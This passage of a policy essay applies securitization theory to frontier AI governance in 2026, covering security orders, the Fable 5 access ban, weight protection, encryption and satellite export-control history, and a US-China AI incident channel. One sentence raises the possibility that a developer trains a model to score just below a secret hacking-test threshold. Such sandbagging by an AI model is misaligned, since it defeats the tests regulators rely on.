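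Opponents can also object that officials who invoke security do not always deregulate. Trump's June 2026 order ruled out compulsory licensing, but according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, it also put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models need special attention. This is a fair criticism of anyone who equates security treatment with fewer rules, but it mostly doesn't apply to Abiri, who thinks national security itself calls for stronger regulation. Abiri also argues against racing on the grounds that democracies cannot make AI safe by building it first if others can obtain their models, as happened when the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. That argument supports Arnold too, because it is a reason to guard the weights.

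### Who decides how much danger is acceptable?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that a race lowers the standard of safety people apply. Engineers call this standard a risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people already accept.

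Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and let society decide what is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say this has not happened with AI. Without agreed thresholds, companies and AI safety organizations have substituted their own judgements, which the supposed race with China distorts. The worse a delay seems, the more danger looks acceptable. Unreliable systems then reach the armed forces and critical infrastructure sooner, where an adversary can exploit their flaws, so the effort to stay ahead makes the country less secure.

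One can reply that delay also kills people, because it can leave an army without a working defence against AI-assisted attacks. A reactor is also easier to assess than a general-purpose model because it has one main purpose. The model may draft letters in one office and help select targets in another, so no single failure rate describes it. But that is a reason to set a separate threshold for each use, much stricter for selecting targets than for drafting letters.

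The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports only part of their argument. The military wanted fewer restrictions, as they would expect, but Anthropic insisted that its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, so technologists do not always push for lower standards. By Starr's reasoning, neither a company's usage policy nor a deadline from the defence secretary is a good way to decide how much risk the public should bear. Congress could set the limit after hearing from both the company and the Pentagon.

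### Unequal access and captured companies

In its analysis of the June 2026 measures, RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention. But it describes three harmful consequences of deciding in secret who gets to use the most capable models: fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

Fragmentation means that each lab and government sets its own terms. Security researchers may not know how much access they have received or how thoroughly it lets them test a model. Europe's code of practice asks labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. The US government has added a classified threshold that outsiders cannot check. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework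 covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

Officials have some reason for secrecy. A published test of hacking ability could reveal which weaknesses the government fears, and a developer might train its model to score just below the limit. But officials could keep the test questions secret while publishing who makes the decision, how long the decision may take and how a company can appeal.

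Exclusion mainly affects other countries. The Fable 5 directive showed allies that they could lose access to a model overnight, and RUSI expects this to encourage national AI projects and the use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. It points to a British consortium, including the defence company BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and to Singapore's decision to build on Alibaba's Qwen. These projects are weak evidence of the directive's effects, because governments were pursuing AI independence before it. For now, most allies may also have no equally good alternative and may come back to American models. Still, a hospital in Lyon that cannot rely on an American model has a reason to choose a slightly worse one.

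RUSI uses "capture" to mean that a government gains control over companies by negotiating with them one at a time. The term usually describes the opposite, an industry that controls its regulator. A lab that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request for early access, while a rival may accept because being a trusted partner helps it win contracts. But Just Security, a website on national security law, observes that a government unwilling to regulate the most powerful labs still depends on them. A company whose model the armed forces cannot replace might get whatever terms it likes.

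RUSI's remedy is a published standard for access that applies to every lab. Standards take years, though, while new models arrive every few months. RUSI proposes agreeing on minimum rules first, such as what triggers a review, and formal standards later. That seems workable if governments accept that the first rules will be crude.

Mailyn Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, are worried about Congress's reasoning. They warn that the word "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for thinking through hard policy choices. The bills they mention show how much the word leaves open:

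| Bill | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security, who could slow or halt frontier models |
| Senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill | Private actors |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department and independent auditors |

People who agree that AI makes hacking easier can still disagree about which bill to pass, because the choice depends on how far they trust a cabinet secretary to act fairly, or a company to shut down its own product. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", a claim about institutions that no technical test can confirm.

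The term "cybersecurity" refers to a real discipline with useful principles, such as giving each person only the access a task requires. Using the term can also help legislators who disagree about superintelligence agree on limited measures. These advantages are greatest when a bill specifies the attack it is meant to prevent. Cybersecurity is a poor reason for a general power to stop models, because a government could also use that power in a trade dispute or a quarrel over a contract.

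### When is an emergency justified?

Wæver generally prefers to leave issues to ordinary politics because leaders can easily abuse appeals to security. Paul Roe questioned that preference in a 2012 article, *Is Securitization a "Negative" Concept?* Critics of securitization say that it lets a few people decide in haste and that it divides the world into friends and enemies. Roe replied that neither result is inevitable. Legislators can still scrutinize an urgent measure, and ordinary politics is often less open than its defenders suggest. But scrutiny does not guarantee a good decision, as when Britain's Parliament debated and approved the invasion of Iraq.

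In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that governments will securitize frontier AI regardless of what critics prefer, because the dangers are real and states do not leave powerful weapons in private hands. He fears that control will pass to intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, and wants security measures that distribute some of the power. If he is right, a way to tell good emergency measures from bad ones is more useful than a general preference against them.

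Rita Floyd sets out criteria for when securitization is justified in *The Morality of Security* (2019). Her just securitization theory adapts just war theory, which sets moral conditions for starting, fighting and ending a war. Unlike Wæver, she requires a judgement about whether the danger is real. Her criteria, paraphrased, are as follows.

For starting a securitization:

1. Just cause: a real danger is likely enough to destroy a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or people, or to destroy what is essential to them.
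2. Just referent object: the thing to be protected deserves it because it meets basic human needs.
3. Right intention: those who declare the emergency sincerely want to protect that thing.
4. Proportionality: the expected good exceeds the expected harm.
5. Chance of success: emergency action is more likely than the alternatives to remove the danger.

For carrying it out:

6. Fit: the measures address only the danger that justified them.
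7. Least harm: the measures are effective and cause as little harm as possible.
8. Rights: officials respect the relevant human rights.

For ending it:

9. Timing: a just securitization ends when the danger has gone, and an unjust one ends immediately.
10. Declaration: officials announce the end and stop using the emergency language and measures.
11. Repair: they take steps to prevent the emergency from starting again.

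Floyd's *The Duty to Secure* (2024) adds that securitization can be obligatory. This addresses a weakness in Wæver's position, which deals more with governments that declare needless emergencies than with those that ignore real ones.

The criteria are hard to apply in practice, mainly because the officials who want emergency powers usually hold the secret evidence about the danger and can declare that they have met every condition. Nobody can reliably calculate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, either. The criteria are still useful because, even without the secret evidence, outsiders can often check whether the measures fit the threat, what harm they do and whether they respect rights.

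### Requiring developers to protect their weights

Suppose the president, without a vote in Congress, ordered every frontier AI developer to keep the weights of its most capable models in audited data centres and let the government vet everyone with access to them.

Whether there is just cause would depend on the model stolen. If China stole a chatbot slightly better than its own, the United States would suffer a commercial loss but survive. Theft of a model that could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus would provide just cause, because the thief could pass it on and nobody could recall the copies. Theft of a superintelligence might also qualify, if its owner could use it to dominate other countries. The order should therefore cover only models that pose such dangers, as in Arnold's highest tier.

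The people at risk clearly qualify as a referent object, but a company's market share does not. Sincerity is harder to check from outside. It would suggest sincerity if the order applied to every developer with a comparable model, and insincerity if auditors began asking why a model refused military tasks.

Vetting would probably do the most harm. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. If officials treated that background as disqualifying, American labs would lose some of their best staff, some of whom might go to Chinese competitors. The order could also make it harder for outside scientists to study dangerous models, though customers would keep their access over the internet. With fair vetting and secure access for outside researchers, the benefits could exceed the harm.

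The order has more trouble meeting the fifth criterion, because an ordinary statute could probably achieve the same result. Members of both parties seem willing to make companies protect their weights, and a law would last longer than an order, which the next president could revoke. An emergency order would be easier to justify if intelligence showed that a theft was imminent and Congress could not act in time. Even then, the order should expire once Congress has had time to vote.

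Delay could make that emergency more likely. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how suddenly AI capabilities can improve, Lawfare warned that unprepared policymakers might only be able to crack down on another such jump or accept it. A statute passed before a crisis would reduce the need for extraordinary measures later.

To meet the criteria for conduct, vetting would have to examine people's behaviour and connections, give them a right of appeal, and not treat birthplace as evidence of disloyalty. Audits would have to be limited to security. The emergency would have a natural end, because there is little point in guarding a model's weights as a state secret once anyone can download an equally capable model. Officials could then announce that the order no longer covered the guarded model and keep only ordinary commercial protection for it.

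A statute would not need to pass Floyd's test, since ordinary politics does not require a threat to survival. Fist and colleagues offer a more suitable standard for it, which is that measures should have few downsides even if the feared danger never appears, and should not create an apparatus that officials can easily misuse. Better protection for valuable files comes close to meeting that standard, but security clearances for half a company's researchers might not.

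### Barring foreign nationals from a model

The Fable 5 directive, which barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models because of a suspected jailbreak, is much harder to justify under the same criteria. It is uncertain whether the government had a just cause, because it did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious the jailbreak was. A jailbreak that let anyone disable a power grid might be a just cause, but an ordinary flaw in a chatbot's safeguards would not.

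Nobody disputes that Americans deserve protection from cyber-attacks. It is less clear whether the administration's concern was sincere, because it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The dispute does not prove bad faith, since officials can dislike a company and still be right about its product.

The harm was large. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Anthropic chose to suspend access for everyone, but officials should have foreseen that. An outage that long might have been justified to prevent an attack on hospitals, but not to fix a minor flaw.

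Instead of issuing an order, the government could have shown Anthropic the evidence and asked it to repair the flaw within days, or to switch off the affected functions in the meantime. If Anthropic had refused, the case for an order would have been much stronger. Without evidence that officials had tried these steps, or had no time to, we can't conclude that emergency action offered the best chance of success.

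The directive fails most clearly on fit, because it excluded people by citizenship when a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. It also shut out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped repair the model. A short suspension for everybody would have suited the danger better, though it sounds more drastic. If the concern was espionage by particular governments, officials could have targeted people working for those governments.

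That mismatch also creates a problem under the criterion on rights. A government may sometimes treat foreigners differently, such as when it hires spies. But citizenship was such a poor guide to who would misuse Fable 5 that it could not justify excluding people who lived and worked legally in the United States. This objection would hold even if the secret evidence showed a serious flaw.

The government did not handle the end of the controls much better. Access returned in less than three weeks, which is fast for an emergency measure. But when Trump publicly withdrew his description of Anthropic as a threat, he did not explain what had happened to the flaw. RUSI reports that technology and security executives had asked the administration to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. Publishing the findings on this jailbreak, once Anthropic had repaired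 it, would have been a good start, because other developers could have learned what to fix and what might lead the government to stop one of their models.

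## How have other technologies been returned to ordinary politics?

The Fable 5 controls lasted less than three weeks, but the United States has restricted other commercial technologies for much longer. It classed most encryption software as munitions until 1996, and communications satellites from 1999 to 2014. Companies now export most products of both kinds under the rules for civilian goods that also have military uses. Securitization theorists have written less about this kind of return to ordinary politics, called desecuritization, than about how issues become security problems.

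### Why nobody can declare an issue safe

This neglect is odd, because Wæver's 1989 working paper, according to Baele and Thomson, paid more attention to desecuritization than to securitization. In discussing détente, Wæver borrowed Egbert Jahn's formula that the task was to turn threats into challenges, which governments could handle by ordinary political and economic means. East and West did some of this in their talks on human rights. When they argued about what counted as interference in a country's internal affairs, they were also negotiating how much contact with the West an Eastern government could suppress as a danger.

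A government cannot desecuritize an issue simply by announcing that it is safe. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) argues that a politician who formally declares that an issue is no longer a threat is still speaking the language of security. Similarly, a pilot who tells passengers that there is no bomb on board makes them think about bombs. On Wæver's account, people leave a security problem behind only when they start discussing the matter in other terms, such as cost or individual rights.

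Official announcements are still useful. When a government lifts a curfew, people are free to go out again, even if they remain frightened. Floyd's requirement that officials declare an emergency over is mainly about what the government may do, while Hansen's puzzle is about how people think. Government powers and public attitudes can each change without the other.

Hansen describes two further obstacles. Secrecy can deprive the public of the information that would make it demand a return to ordinary politics. Once an agency has made its response to a threat routine, officials no longer need to make speeches about the threat, so critics have no public claim to refute.

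### Four ways out

Hansen sorts the cases that other scholars have studied into four forms:

- Stabilization: the parties stop treating an issue as an emergency, although the conflict behind it continues. Détente is the original example. Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries may be another, since tension with Slovakia returned in 2011 when Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad.
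- Replacement: one threat fades while another takes its place. Turkey came to see Syria and Iran as less of a danger while it worried more about northern Iraq.
- Rearticulation: a political solution deals with the original grievance, and people come to understand the issue in new terms. Danes and Germans fought over their border region in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920 and later policies towards the minorities on each side turned the border into a matter that hardly anyone argues about.
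- Silencing: people disappear from the discussion of security although they may still be in danger. After Sierra Leone's civil war, international agencies and their local partners described female soldiers as abductees and camp followers, and funds to reintegrate former fighters went to men.

A real case can combine several forms. Some scholars follow the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt in believing that a political community needs an enemy, so they think replacement is inevitable. The Danish border is evidence against this view, because the minorities there did not go on to find a new threat to their identity. Silencing fits the theory least well, because an issue can drop out of sight without anybody debating or solving it. Researchers therefore can't treat the end of alarming speeches as proof that an issue has returned to ordinary politics.

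### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and American law classed it as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Congress had also barred the courts from reviewing the government's decision to put an item on the Munitions List, which was a larger departure from ordinary politics than the licence requirement.

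In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, a method that lets strangers communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes this as a challenge to the government's monopoly on codes. *Clipper Meets Apple vs. FBI* (Schulze, 2017) reports that in 1979 Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography would seriously damage the agency's work.

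Americans could use strong encryption within the United States, but the export rules affected them too, because few companies wanted to build a separate, weaker version for export. In the mid-1990s, exporters could generally get easy approval only for keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. In 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

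### The Clipper chip

When AT&T began developing a telephone for encrypted calls in 1992, the NSA rushed to produce its own chip, called Clipper. The chip would encrypt calls, but the government would keep copies of the keys, and police with a warrant could use them to listen in. The White House announced the scheme in April 1993 as a voluntary standard.

Officials argued that drug traffickers and terrorists would otherwise be able to talk in secret. Critics asked why a trafficker would buy a telephone he knew the police could tap. They also warned that somebody might steal the database of keys. Schulze reports that about 80% of Americans opposed the scheme in a 1994 CNN poll, and that a cryptographer then found a flaw in the design. Companies sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of the telephones, mostly to the government, and the administration quietly gave up the scheme.

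The Clipper chip was a failed securitizing move whose audience, unusually, was customers. Because the scheme was voluntary, they could reject it by buying a different telephone, without waiting for Congress or a court. The government, however, continued to restrict exports.

### Publishing code

Encryption software is harder to stop at a border than a missile because people can print its code or send it over the internet. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges.

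Other programmers took the government to court. The State Department let Philip Karn export a textbook that contained encryption code but refused to let him export the same code on a disk. A judge dismissed his challenge in 1996, partly because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the Munitions List. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, had more success with a constitutional argument. He argued that programmers use code to exchange ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it was a form of censorship.

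A federal judge in San Francisco agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and an appeals panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The full appeals court then set the panel's decision aside to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the court could rule. In April 2000 a different appeals court held that freedom of speech covers computer code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, but it did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional. The lawsuits gave the government a reason to relax the controls but never produced a final judgment against them.

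### A new department and a new rule

On 15 November 1996, President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. He explained in a memorandum (White House, 1996) that ordinary people and businesses increasingly used encryption to protect their privacy, that the encryption market mattered to the American economy, and that Commerce could control exports without endangering national security.

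Exporters gained less from the change of department than might be expected. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) imposed new national security and foreign policy controls on the same products. Clinton also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a role in reviewing licences. His memorandum directed that encryption go back on the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law that did not allow adequate controls. Officials could consider whether foreign companies already sold similar products, but the White House did not require them to lift controls if so.

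The administration had also kept the central idea of the Clipper chip. The Federal Register (1996) describes a plan for a worldwide key management system. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government now described encryption in terms of privacy and trade, but it still expected to be able to read encrypted data. By its official label, encryption was desecuritized in 1996, but exporters had to wait until 2000 for most of the benefits.

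By then the controls had lost much of their support. A 1996 National Research Council study had concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in 1999 more than half the members of the House sponsored a bill to relax the rules.

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government customers almost everywhere. According to USIA (2000), the main exceptions were the seven countries that the State Department listed as sponsors of terrorism, including Iran, Cuba and North Korea. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States. The Fable 5 directive later placed a similar restriction on Anthropic's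 staff. In October 2000 a further rule with the same title dropped a thirty-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

The government never fully abolished the controls. A decade later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) was still revising the requirements for licences and reports. By then the controls mostly concerned specialists in export law, so part of the subject had moved from public debate into technical administration. Hansen would not automatically count that as a return to politics, because an official who settles a contested question in a technical rule also takes it away from the public.

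The new policy survived the attacks of September 2001. Within days, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law giving the government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea the following month.

### The locked iPhone

The argument returned after Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in 2014. James Comey, the FBI director, warned that investigators were losing access to evidence. The next year, in internal messages that *The Washington Post* published, intelligence officials complained that Congress was hostile to new legislation but suggested that a terrorist attack could change this.

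In December 2015, a married couple killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. In February 2016, the FBI obtained a court order, based on a law from 1789, that required Apple to help it unlock an iPhone one of them had used. Apple would have had to write software to disable the features that stop someone from trying one passcode after another. It refused, and a judge in Brooklyn ruled for Apple in a similar case. The FBI then got into the phone with another company's help and dropped its demand. It found nothing valuable on the phone.

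Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* treats the dispute over encryption as a continuation of the fights of the 1990s. Schulze compared the two debates by counting the arguments in 22 texts on the Clipper chip from the 1990s and 42 on Apple from 2016. Supporters of government access made nearly the same case in both. Across the two debates, they argued 39 times that a warrant should entitle investigators to read encrypted messages, and they mentioned terrorists 31 times and criminals 27 times. The main difference was that they emphasized drug traffickers in the 1990s and terrorists and child abusers in 2016.

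Their opponents' arguments had changed more. Harm to American business came up 21 times in the texts on Clipper and only once in those on Apple. In 2016 the critics talked about hackers, stolen data and foreign governments, and they insisted 40 times that the case affected every phone, not just one. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, agreed that the country was safer with unbreakable encryption.

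Schulze found his texts by following references from one to the next, so the counts show which arguments were available rather than how common they were in the country. Even so, the shift means that Apple's supporters defended encryption as protection against a newer danger, cyber-attack, rather than taking it out of the language of security. This looks like what Hansen calls replacement, and it suggests that encryption remained widely available partly because weak encryption had become frightening too.

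The officials who expected an attack to turn politics against encryption were mostly wrong. After the 2015 San Bernardino attack, an early Pew survey found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, but opinion leaned the other way in later polls, and Congress passed no law. The result might have been different if encryption had been more clearly linked to the deaths. Investigators already knew who the attackers were, and the phone turned out not to matter to the case.

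### Satellites

Clinton also finished moving commercial communications satellites to Commerce Department control in 1996, but Congress reversed that decision. American companies often launched their satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap and not very reliable. In February 1996 one of these rockets crashed near a village in southern China and killed at least six people. Engineers from Loral, the American manufacturer of the satellite on board, helped review the accident. Members of Congress accused Loral and another company, Hughes, of teaching China how to build better missiles, since missiles and space rockets have much in common.

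Congress responded with a law that put satellites back on the Munitions List in March 1999 and barred the president from removing them on his own. The controls also covered parts, so a European company that used a single American component needed State Department permission to sell the finished satellite. A French-led manufacturer began advertising satellites that it said had no such components, and China launched several of them. The law did little to stop China from launching advanced satellites, but it gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American suppliers.

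American manufacturers lost a large part of the world market over the next decade. Their trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, estimated that the controls cost them $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the telecommunications industry slumped after 2000 and European competitors were improving anyway. But the industry's complaint was plausible enough to persuade officials with no stake in its profits.

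In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates called for stricter export controls on a smaller number of sensitive technologies. Two years later the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely be removed from the Munitions List. In January 2013 Congress gave the president back the authority to remove them, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites moved to Commerce Department control, though exports to China remained forbidden.

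### What the two cases have in common

| | Encryption | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability | Free programs spread online, and foreign companies sold strong products | European companies sold satellites advertised as free of American parts |
| Commercial pressure | Strong, from software companies, computer makers and banks | Strong, from manufacturers and their suppliers |
| Courts | Several free-speech cases, but no final ruling against the controls | Almost no role |
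| Coalition inside government | Commerce and many members of Congress, with the FBI and NSA largely opposed | Defense, State and Commerce, and finally Congress |
| Disaster | None before the rules changed, and later attacks did not reverse the change | None linked to exported satellites while the stricter controls applied |

Foreign availability was probably the most persuasive point in both cases, because it weakened the claim that export bans improved security. If a hostile government can buy the same product elsewhere, an export ban costs American companies money without protecting anyone. Hayden made a similar argument about encryption, saying that if regulation drove the industry abroad, the American government would have even less influence over it.

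Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation of the timing. The Bureau of Export Administration listed comments on its encryption rules from IBM, Microsoft, Citigroup and several trade associations, but encryption exporters and satellite manufacturers had both complained for years before their rules changed. The satellite rules changed once the Pentagon supported the manufacturers' request, which made it much harder for anyone in Congress to call the release a gift to China. Encryption companies never fully won over the FBI, which may be why the government reopened the dispute with them and not with the satellite industry. Lawsuits helped only the programmers, who could argue that their code was speech.

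Encryption fits rearticulation best, because people came to see what had been a military secret as a normal part of banking, shopping and private conversation. The Apple dispute also involved some replacement. There was some silencing too, since Iranian and Cuban dissidents still could not buy American encryption products, and few people in the debate spoke for them. Satellites are closer to stabilization. The United States still regarded China as a military rival and kept the ban on exports there, but it stopped treating sales to Canada or France with the same suspicion.

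Neither encryption nor satellites clearly met all four tests for securitization. Officials had treated encryption as a munition for so long that no particular speech explains the controls, and Congress restricted satellites by passing a law after a public argument. Both cases are therefore better evidence of how a government relaxes long-standing security controls than of how it ends an emergency.

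Two successes are also too few to show which conditions are necessary. Both come from the same country and the same system of export law, and several combinations of the five possible explanations fit them equally well. Uranium enrichment suggests that foreign availability and commercial interest are not sufficient. Companies in Europe and Russia sell enriched uranium for power stations, but governments still tightly control the centrifuges that produce it, because the same machines can make material for a bomb. No one had traced a mass killing to an exported encryption program or satellite when the government relaxed the rules, so these cases don't show whether it could have relaxed them after one.

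## Can frontier AI be desecuritized once its developers are strategic assets?

In the 1990s, software companies wanted encryption desecuritized because its security status cost them sales. Frontier AI developers have more mixed interests, since being a strategic asset brings them contracts and influence as well as restrictions. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that governments already view advanced AI as a strategic asset. By the four tests, the American government has not fully securitized AI, so it has no single emergency to declare over. A return to ordinary politics would mean replacing particular practices, such as secret criteria and orders aimed at one company, with rules that people can read, debate and challenge in court.

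### Six obstacles

Defence contracts tie the labs to the state. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the rise of "patriotic tech", in which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft seek military contracts and present themselves as supporting American objectives. It warns that armies and technology companies may come to depend on each other. So far, the labs could probably afford to lose this business. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth a tiny fraction of the company's market value, and the company still went public about nine months after Trump's ban. The armed forces would find it harder to separate from the labs, but the Pentagon set a 180-day deadline for removing Claude, so officials evidently thought they could manage without it.

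Private investment may be harder to separate from national security. Large American technology companies put more than $300 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, while investors were growing sceptical about the returns. Chatham House suggests that strategic considerations could put pressure on governments to support the market. A government that rescued AI companies in a crash would probably justify the rescue by their strategic importance, and would then have a financial interest in continuing to describe them that way. For now, a government could absorb the financial cost of no longer treating these companies as strategic, but that cost rises as they build more data centres.

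A president can easily undo secret criteria in law by signing an order to declassify a threshold, but the criteria could last a long time politically because nobody can campaign effectively against a rule they have not seen. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who fears that classified testing could turn the voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order into a de facto licensing system.

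Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, offers a psychological reason why secrecy might sustain itself. People who work with a technology every day judge it by its particular uses and faults, but classification moves decisions to people who know it only from a distance and judge it by what an enemy might do with it. Max does not test this on AI officials, and some people who build AI are counterexamples, since they give some of the gravest warnings about it. Secrecy is still the obstacle to desecuritization most likely to last through neglect, because outsiders lack the information they would need to object.

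Agencies rarely give up a mandate voluntarily. RUSI reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has reoriented its work around national security, and that independent evaluators have begun to move in the same direction. But the FBI and the NSA opposed the release of encryption and largely lost, so agency resistance makes desecuritization harder but does not rule it out. Congress can also strengthen the civilian side. Wiblin suggests adding proper funding for CAISI to the bills that keep the government running, which are hard for a president to veto.

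Companies that profit from strategic status may resist giving it up, and RUSI notes that early-access arrangements can shield them from competitors. However, other labs have seen from Anthropic's experience that officials can also threaten a strategic asset. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI be required to test the most capable models, though without the power to block them, and that federal law override state laws on the same risks. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to make developers, hosting services and users secure the systems they control. These proposals suit OpenAI, which would face one set of rules instead of many and a tester that could not block its products. But lobbying for a favourable statute is ordinary politics, and predictable law could make up for much of what labs would lose by giving up strategic status.

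Of the obstacles to desecuritizing frontier AI, fear that China would exploit American restraint comes closest to being permanent. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, observes that each government first asks whether a proposal would help the other side. She also writes that Western officials expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese officials tend to want trust before they accept the rules.

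This fear is a good reason to be wary of slowing down alone, but a poor reason to keep other decisions out of ordinary politics. China gains little if an American company can appeal against an order or a patient can sue over a faulty product. A government can return those decisions to open law and still try to build better models than China. Where the aim is to restrain AI development, Fist and colleagues recommend building technology that would let countries that distrust each other verify an agreement. With such tools, even this fear might eventually make desecuritization harder rather than impossible.

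### A warning channel and new chip rules

The agreement that Trump and Xi announced after their September 2026 summit in Washington is the best recent evidence on whether the rivalry can become less dangerous. They set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence" and includes a commitment to another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to AI and has the exchange taking place "in November 2026".

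InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announced the US-China communication channel for AI incidents without giving a starting date or defining which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notification and assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital.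 His colleague Melanie Sisson said a warning about nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

By Triolo's standard, the United States was not ready in November. The Super Intelligence Force had only just set up a group on incident reporting, and Congress had not passed a general duty to report. Without that duty, a company might not disclose an accident to Washington, leaving American officials unable to warn Beijing promptly.

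That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the governments had begun the dialogue and were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by 20 November.

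Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told the wider gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China had threatened countermeasures.

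This is at best the beginning of what Hansen calls stabilization, in which rivals stop treating an issue as an emergency while the conflict behind it continues. A warning channel makes accidental escalation less likely, but governments that set one up assume that each side could badly harm the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments announced this one alongside faster work on military crisis communications, so AI remains among the subjects that soldiers discuss. The plan to compare testing methods looks more like ordinary technical cooperation. If officials carry it out, it will be better evidence of desecuritization than the channel.

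Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship can support. Max expects a similar pattern, which he calls "fragmented coexistence": states cooperate on some parts of AI and compete without restraint on others, and neither spreads far into other areas. The events of November fit his prediction well. His main precedent comes from a 2020 study of how trade and energy links between the European Union and Russia survived years of political crisis. But the EU sharply cut its imports of Russian gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so cooperation alongside rivalry can evidently last for years and then end within months.

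### Winning by selling

Rearticulation would require people to understand the contest differently. The administration has partly done this by defining victory as the rest of the world using American chips and software. Chatham House makes a related distinction between three races: to build the most advanced models, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. It thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two than in the first.

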